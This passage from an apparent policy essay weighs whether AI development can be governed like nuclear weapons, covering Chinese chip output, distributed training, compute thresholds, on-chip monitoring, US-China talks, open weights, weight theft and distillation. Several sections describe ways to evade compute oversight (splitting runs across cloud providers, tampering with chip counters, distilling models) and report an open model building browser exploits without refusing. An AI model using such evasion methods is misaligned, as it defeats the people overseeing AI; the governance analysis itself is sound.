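China's main AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000 Ascend 910s in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The better version of the 910 has about four-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so even the full target would have added at most about 320,000 H100-equivalents, half of Epoch AI's median estimate for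 smuggling. The chips also tend to have many defects and to be scattered among developers, which makes large training runs difficult.

Analysts disagree about how far behind China is in chipmaking. Ansari cites one who says Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key areas such as EUV lithography, and another who thinks China's newest chips approach recent Western designs. They may both be right, because a country can design a good chip without being able to make many of them.

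The controls seem to have limited China's computing power much more than its progress in AI. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, it had about 2 million at the end of 2025, which is as much as Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026. Yet Chinese developers have released competitive models within months of the leading American ones. The exact effect of the controls is uncertain because nobody can say how much computing power China would have bought without them.

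Ansari quotes an assessment that the controls are "mostly successful" and the diversion of chips is relatively small. Epoch AI's figures make the claim about diversion hard to accept. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by pushing the rival to make its own chips sooner, while very lax ones allow persistent evasion.

### Training without one big data centre

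Chip controls become harder to enforce if developers can spread a training run over many small sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own share of the text, and after every step all the groups exchange their proposed changes to the weights. For a model with 10 billion weights, these changes take up about 20 gigabytes per step. If a step takes 23 seconds, the connection has to carry about 7 gigabits a second.

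Low-communication training lets each site work alone for longer. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it for, say, 100 steps. The sites then average the changes they have made and continue from the result. If they also round each number to one byte, they need to exchange only 10 gigabytes every 38 minutes:

- 10 gigabytes ÷ 2,280 seconds ≈ 35 megabits a second

Many home internet connections can handle that. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model may learn less from the same computation.

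In 2024, the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, across three continents, with the sites synchronising every 38 minutes. Training on about a trillion tokens took some 6 × 10²² FLOP. Each site had to hold the whole model and its running totals, about 160 gigabytes, so the participants used data-centre servers with eight H100s each rather than ordinary machines. Training across many sites is much further along than training on gaming cards.

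A larger run followed in March 2026. Volunteers coordinating through a blockchain, somewhat as Goertzel proposes for Hyperon, trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was no longer near the top by then.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest runs of this kind had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the frontier. If the frontier in mid-2026 was near 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Covenant-72B was about 5,000 times smaller. At those rates the volunteers would catch up in:

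- log(5,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 6 years

Growing that fast is easy from a tiny start but harder when it requires adding millions of chips. The large companies can use the same methods far more easily. Epoch AI's researchers have also sketched a 10-gigawatt training run divided among about two dozen sites, but each site would draw over 400 megawatts, and all of them would be visible by satellite.

The more immediate problem is that a developer can hide a medium-sized training run by splitting it among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a RAND calculation in which BLOOM's training run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP is split into 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP each. Unless the cloud companies share information, none would notice anything unusual. Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to spot frontier runs within a decade.

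### Where to draw the line

Any treaty on AI chips must distinguish the hardware it controls from ordinary hardware. The IAEA can base its threshold for uranium on physics, but the proposed thresholds for chips differ by a factor of several thousand.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed one of the higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and systems that run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". It gives the same hardware figure as an example but sets its first training limit at 10²⁵ FLOP.

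In late 2025, MIRI's researchers published a draft agreement with far lower limits. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move it to a monitored site.

| | Largest training run | Hardware limit, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100,000 |
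| Al Ramiah and colleagues' example | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 100,000 |
| US remote-access rule | none | about 750 |
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |

Under MIRI's limits, a cluster of 16 H100s could go unmonitored, but at 30% of peak speed it would need almost seven years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could quietly do a forbidden run on it. Aguirre's hardware limit leaves less margin, since a cluster just below it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 13 months. But MIRI's hardware limit would be much harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s have about the same useful speed as 48 gaming cards, and inspectors would have to find clusters 1/75 the size of the average server listing that CNAS found on the black market.

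Better algorithms weaken all these limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a treaty must lower its limit just as fast to keep that capability out of reach. The last column shows how long one gaming card, at 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would need in ten years' time to reach the same capability.

| Limit today | Equivalent in 5 years | Equivalent in 10 years | One gaming card |
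|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²² | 5.4 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 20 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2 days |

These figures are probably too pessimistic about the treaty, because the threefold rate of progress may not last and small developers may not benefit from all of it. They also leave out memory. But even half that rate, measured in orders of magnitude, would make any fixed limit out of date within a few years.

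The limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose is meant to prevent a particular danger, so they would have an expert panel lower it whenever a model reached a known level of ability with less compute than before. Regulators of commercial AI are under pressure to raise theirs. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and some advisers want to raise that threshold to 10²⁶. They want the rules to keep applying only to the largest models, which requires raising the threshold over time.

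Developers can also get around a training limit without a new algorithm. They can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it, or let a model reason for longer when it answers. They could also train a large model, keep it private and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit.

MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well as chips, so that the limit doesn't have to fall as far. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, accepts that people might do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years if work on chips and algorithms continues. It argues that a ban adopted now would be no more intrusive for most people than nuclear controls. This argument depends on the research restrictions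 working, and the *Progressive* case gives some reason to doubt that they would.

### What a chip could report about itself

Inspectors would learn more if chips recorded how they were used. Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working and puts some in more than one group. Ansari bases the ratings on published research, not new tests, and chooses the more cautious rating where sources disagree.

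| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | site inspections, cloud billing records, power meters, customs data |
| Near term | identity checks on cloud customers, a chip register, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | counting operations on the chip, proof of training, built-in off switches |
| Speculative | training that starts only after several governments approve it cryptographically |

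Location checks, which Hendrycks and colleagues also propose, are the most promising of the near-term measures. Several dozen servers in known places would be enough to locate chips by timing their replies, and by one estimate the network would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. American officials have reportedly already hidden trackers in some shipments, which is a cruder way to get the same information.

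Counting a chip's operations is harder. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Secure counters, or off switches that need regular renewal, would have to withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time. One design puts 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip, which would use only about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Ansari suspects that blocks this small would have too little room for protection against electrical attacks.

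Proof of training works more like an audit. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data used between saves. An inspector then repeats the computation for a random sample of these intervals. If 5% of the records were false and the inspector repeated 100 intervals, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But this only tests the runs a developer declares. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq, where the declared material was mostly in order but the weapons programme was elsewhere. To rule out secret training, inspectors would also need to know what every other chip was doing.

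Ansari argues that chips should be required to show evidence of tampering, not to resist it perfectly. A company would probably give up once cheating cost more than compliance. A government could break open individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be slow and would leave traces for inspectors to find. Ansari worries more that a state could plant a hidden weakness at the factory, because every chip would then contain it.

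The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If efficiency triples every year, a compute limit set today would have to be about 400 to 6,600 times lower by then. China might also be making many more of its own chips, in factories that American rules don't cover.

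### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China has little reason to accept chips that another country can track or switch off. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the company's chips had tracking and shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. The IAEA, by contrast, inspects countries that have agreed to inspections, and it cannot shut down a reactor remotely. A chip register that included China would therefore need its consent.

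The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about chip export controls. Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, and *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept export controls out of the discussion. Days later, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November.

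Bessent has suggested that the US-China AI dialogue could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing welcomed the dialogue and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* adds model testing and human oversight to the list of subjects.

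Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations currently allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

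Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, and would leave both countries free to train any AI they liked.

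China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That week Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. No government would offer a rival its old enriched uranium on those terms. The remark makes sense if the controls are meant to keep China a few years behind, but a Blackwell chip will be able to train a model in 2029 that is at least as capable as one it can train now.

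## How far skills, methods and finished models spread

Chips are useless to a group that doesn't know how to train a model on them. In the argument from ordinary computers, this is a small obstacle, because many people can program and the mathematics and cognitive science are in print. When people first made that argument, nobody had built anything close to AGI, so they were guessing which knowledge would matter. Those guesses can now be partly checked against the systems that companies have built since then.

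### What the leading systems drew on

Training a language model takes fairly ordinary mathematics. In the first two years of university, a science student learns most of the calculus, linear algebra and probability it requires. Backpropagation has been well known since the 1980s, and Google researchers published the design of the transformer in 2017. But researchers can't work out from the mathematics alone which settings will work. They found the scaling laws by fitting curves to the results of many training runs, and they choose most other details of a model by experiment too, which requires chips.

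Programming skill is a higher barrier than the argument suggests, because a program that trains a small model on one card will not simply run on a thousand. Meta's researchers ran into this problem when they tried to match GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a detailed paper in 2020. Their version, OPT-175B, was the same size and took about 1,000 GPUs two months to train. They had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times because machines failed or the model's error jumped. The result roughly matched GPT-3, two years after OpenAI's paper. Meta also published the engineers' logbook, which made much of their tacit knowledge available to anyone.

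Cognitive science influenced AI most early on. In the 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built one of the first neural networks that could learn, and in 1986 another psychologist, David Rumelhart, helped to popularise backpropagation. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, borrowed ideas from experiments on animals. Cognitive science has contributed much less to recent language models. The transformer, for example, came out of work on machine translation.

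Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers should have expected this. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build human knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but as computers became cheaper, general methods that could use more computation did better. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had hoped to give programs a human understanding of the game. Sutton concluded that the contents of a mind are too complicated to write down, and that programmers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

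Sutton's account simplifies the history a little, since Deep Blue's programmers also had a grandmaster help tune how it evaluated positions. But if Sutton is broadly right, a project can do without a theory of the mind, which removes one possible barrier. It also needs a lot of computation, which supports the case for guarding chips.

Byrnes and Goertzel both expect AGI to come from a better understanding of how minds work. Byrnes disagrees with Sutton less than he seems to, because Sutton objects to building in knowledge and Byrnes wants to copy a learning algorithm that starts with none. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that he also doubts LLMs will lead to AGI, because they imitate people and don't learn from their own experience. Goertzel's Hyperon is closer to what Sutton warned against because, although it also learns, its designers decided in advance which parts should use logic.

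If Byrnes is right, published science is not yet enough to build AGI, because by his own account nobody knows how the cortex's algorithm works. The claim that anyone could build AGI from public knowledge would become true only after somebody worked that out and published it.

### Whether know-how is scarce

AI researchers' pay depends on how much their employer can gain from their skills, as well as on how few people have those skills. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That is around twice what their counterparts at the Chinese company DeepSeek earn, after adjusting for the cost of living. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, so a researcher who could save 1% of that would be worth nearly $100 million a quarter. A group that only wanted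 a working model might manage with people whom Anthropic would not hire.

Meta's recent history is better evidence that skill matters. It had plenty of chips in 2025, but its Llama 4 models were disappointing, and it spent heavily on hiring researchers from its rivals. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, compared with 158 for the best model available at the time. Meta probably also improved its data and used more compute, so the new staff may not account for all of the improvement. Still, it seems a rich company can buy the missing skills in about a year.

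Estimates of training compute from the same index also suggest that skill matters a lot:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about 1/86 as much compute as Grok 4 and scored slightly higher half a year later. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and none of the figures includes compute used for experiments, but the gap is too large for estimation errors alone to explain.

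Companies now keep many of their methods secret. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week study of AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, gave commercial reasons but also said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

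Such secrets may not last long. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model, without publishing its training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and published its weights and training method.

The core of DeepSeek's method is simple. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks the answers and gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The software then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the others:

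- advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. After training on many problems, the model tends to reason for longer and to check its own work.

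Epoch AI notes that several other companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible helps a great deal, as it did for the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), observes that many Chinese companies roughly caught up with the best open models in only six months.

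All these companies already had skilled staff and many chips. DeepSeek built R1 on a big model it had trained earlier, and Epoch AI puts the total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's. R1 may also have been less useful than its test scores suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. If so, imitators matched the leaders' test scores well before their models became as useful.

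Epoch AI also doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth as much compute. A company that learns a rival's method on the day of release still has to train a new model, which might take three months, during which the rival keeps working. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two smaller Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They would be unlikely to do this if they could simply copy the results. Large companies also learn from small ones, particularly when the small ones publish their work.

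Know-how therefore seems to spread within months among companies that already train large models, much faster than nuclear weapons skills did. But this is a much weaker claim than saying that ordinary programming skill is enough.

### Whether AI lowers the skill needed

AI itself might make up for missing skills. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's models now produce code faster than its staff can review it. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process gains when one part gets faster:

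- overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work and AI makes it 12 times faster. The whole process gets only 1.6 times faster, and it would get only 1.7 times faster even if the code appeared instantly.

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, and people still had to choose the tasks.

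METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

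METR's own estimate relies on tests with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence behind it, which is a common problem. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) independently tested AI agents on research questions with no simple right answer. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude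 Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to GPUs. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

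The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both used other AI systems as reviewers, which found many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither rethought its approach. They also left more than half of their model budgets unspent.

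Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, but both companies have since released stronger models.

The results from Kirgis and colleagues are compatible with Anthropic's figures because people at Anthropic choose the questions and decide when an approach has failed, while the study left both decisions to the agents. How much this difference matters depends on how AI companies make progress. Agents are already good at improving a number that a program can check, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at the forefront of AI development is of this kind.

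AI has probably reduced a small project's need for engineering skill much more than its need for research judgement. It has also made published methods easier to copy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. A group with two or three good researchers might therefore no longer need a large team of engineers.

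But the big companies benefit from the same help, and can afford more of it. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, according to Mint. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic hasn't released the models behind the recent acceleration. So AI may widen the leaders' advantage in building new systems, even as it lets more people build systems like last year's.

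### What a copy of the weights is good for

Someone who can't train a good model may not need to, because many developers publish the weights of theirs. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model in private, adapt it to a new task and train away its safeguards. Nobody can monitor this use or take back the downloaded copies.

Each working copy of a model still needs hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight each. If those two servers could run 100 agents at once, a group that wanted as many agents as Anthropic's platform runs would need 4,800 H100s. Controls on chips can therefore limit how much people do with a model even after its weights are public.

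The weights are also a poor guide to building a better model. They don't include the training data, the code that managed the chips or the record of failed experiments. Someone who has the weights can improve the model by training it further, but they would need most of what the original developer had to make a much stronger successor.

An attacker can do some kinds of harm with an existing model, without knowing how to train one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model figured out what the fixes were for and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

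### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyber attacks alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates.

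Epoch AI later published lags for its own index of cyber ability and for a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The estimates compare as follows:

| Test | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index of capabilities | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Complete simulated attacks | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
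| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Index of cyber ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure for general ability may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. It corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on the index, which takes about seven months to gain at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The two figures can differ because the best score rises in jumps, whereas the lag is the time since a closed model first did as well as today's open one. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, also finds that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. But some private testers use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

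AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up in cyber attacks. AISI warned that this trend might not continue, because two closed models had improved unusually sharply in April 2026. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart supports the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American models. K3 also did not refuse to help with the attacks.

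A short lag leaves defenders little time to prepare. AISI also found that open models are cheap to use. A long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

People are using these models on a large scale. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that open-weight models from five Chinese companies were the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in July 2026. This overstates their popularity, since most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. But it supports Horowitz and Kahn's argument that many users are satisfied with a model slightly behind the best.

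The supply of strong open models depends on perhaps a dozen companies, several of which have changed their policies. Baidu began publishing its weights after DeepSeek's success. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Governments could try to persuade or compel these companies to stop releasing open models, much as they restrict the suppliers of nuclear equipment. The main difficulties are that many of the companies are Chinese and that models already published would stay in circulation.

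### Theft and imitation

A closed model can still spread if somebody steals its weights. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers, and within about a week copies were circulating on the internet. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model belonging to the French company. Both leaks came from people with legitimate access. Spies who stole the weights of a leading model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the small number of known thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

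Stealing a finished model means copying the file that holds its weights. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is 3.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. An ordinary gigabit connection could send it in eight hours. If the developer limits outgoing data from the storage system to 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes 33 days, and the developer has a better chance of noticing the theft. Anthropic began using such limits in 2025.

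A rival can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training a weaker model on the stronger one's answers. People loosely call this distillation. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

Much less can be enough. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens will do to distil R1, and the arithmetic for a model with 14 billion weights is:

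- 6 × 14 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The eight gaming cards from the earlier example could do that in about five days, and they have enough memory for a model of this size. Anyone using them would still need a model to start from. DeepSeek's distilled version of R1 with 14 billion weights began as a Qwen2.5 model, which Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many.

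The results depend on the size of the student model. On GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, R1 scores 71.5%, the distilled version with 14 billion weights scores 59.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. Small models lose even more on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar ability severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. The savings can be far larger for one narrow skill, such as mathematics, which is worrying if the skill is dangerous. But a distilled model is generally weaker than its teacher, and companies can withhold their best models from the public. Learning to reason well across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer can't replace by copying another model's answers.

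None of this has a close parallel in nuclear weapons. A country can't make plutonium by studying another country's explosions. Nuclear controls only have to stop people from producing or taking the material, while AI controls would also have to cover who may ask a model questions and how many they may ask.

### Restricting better training methods

Governments could also try to slow the spread of AI by restricting research, as MIRI's team proposes. In 2026 people argued online about whether this could work as restrictions on weapons research do. One supporter thought most computer scientists would barely notice, because officials would step in only when someone was about to publish, for example, a method that doubled the efficiency of training. In the supporter's account, AI chips costing more than about $1,000 would run only programs with an approved digital signature, as iPhones and games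 consoles already do. The supporter was about 85% confident that stopping large industrial projects would be enough, because independent researchers would not succeed any time soon.

The supporter gave the IAEA too much credit by saying it had curtailed research into cheaper bombs. The agency has no power to ban research. Countries that accept its stricter inspection rules must declare some of their research on nuclear fuel, but secrecy about weapon design comes from national laws like the one in the *Progressive* case.

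A critic cited the example of enriching uranium with lasers, which scientists have studied since the 1970s. Somebody might eventually find a version that works in a basement with ordinary parts. But as far as the critic knew, the basic research is legal everywhere, and the authorities would intervene only if someone tried to build a system that could enrich kilograms of uranium. The critic recalled a 1980s book that devoted a chapter to the technique and promising directions for research without mentioning the danger.

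The supporter accepted this and wanted to draw the line for AI in the same place, at the last step before a dangerous application. That step is harder to recognise in AI. Google's researchers presented the transformer as a better way to translate, and an official reading their paper in 2017 would have had little reason to stop it. Governments could still monitor uranium if someone found a cheap way to enrich it, but they would have no such material to monitor if someone found a cheap way to train AGI on ordinary computers.

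Participants also disagreed about how many people would defy a ban. Hardly anyone designs better bombs as a hobby, but many people enjoy improving AI algorithms and could make money from it. The supporter replied that governments would probably adopt such a ban only if AI research had already become shameful, as work on nuclear weapons is in many circles, and that the stigma would keep most talent and money away. This seems plausible for companies and universities, but less so for someone who, like Goertzel, thinks AGI would do enormous good.

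The supporter thought that with such controls it would take more than a century before anyone could train a dangerous system on a laptop. Another participant expected that without the controls, clusters too small to count as data centres could train models better than today's best in 10 to 15 years. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the first assumes that the research stops and the second assumes that it continues.

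The most serious objection concerned small groups of theorists. One participant, who doubted that today's learning methods have much to do with AGI, thought a ban would greatly slow the companies that turn ideas into products but barely slow the research that leads to AGI. Theorists need little money and few chips, and their work may not look like AI research. The ban would also remove the impressive products and alarming demonstrations from which governments now learn about progress. A few specialists might recognise the important ideas as they appeared, but they would have much less evidence to show anyone else.

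Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of the most valuable improvements appear only at large scale. If AGI comes from today's methods, this would help a ban, because people without big clusters would struggle to tell which ideas were important. If AGI comes from a new theory, officials may not notice anything until somebody has a working system.
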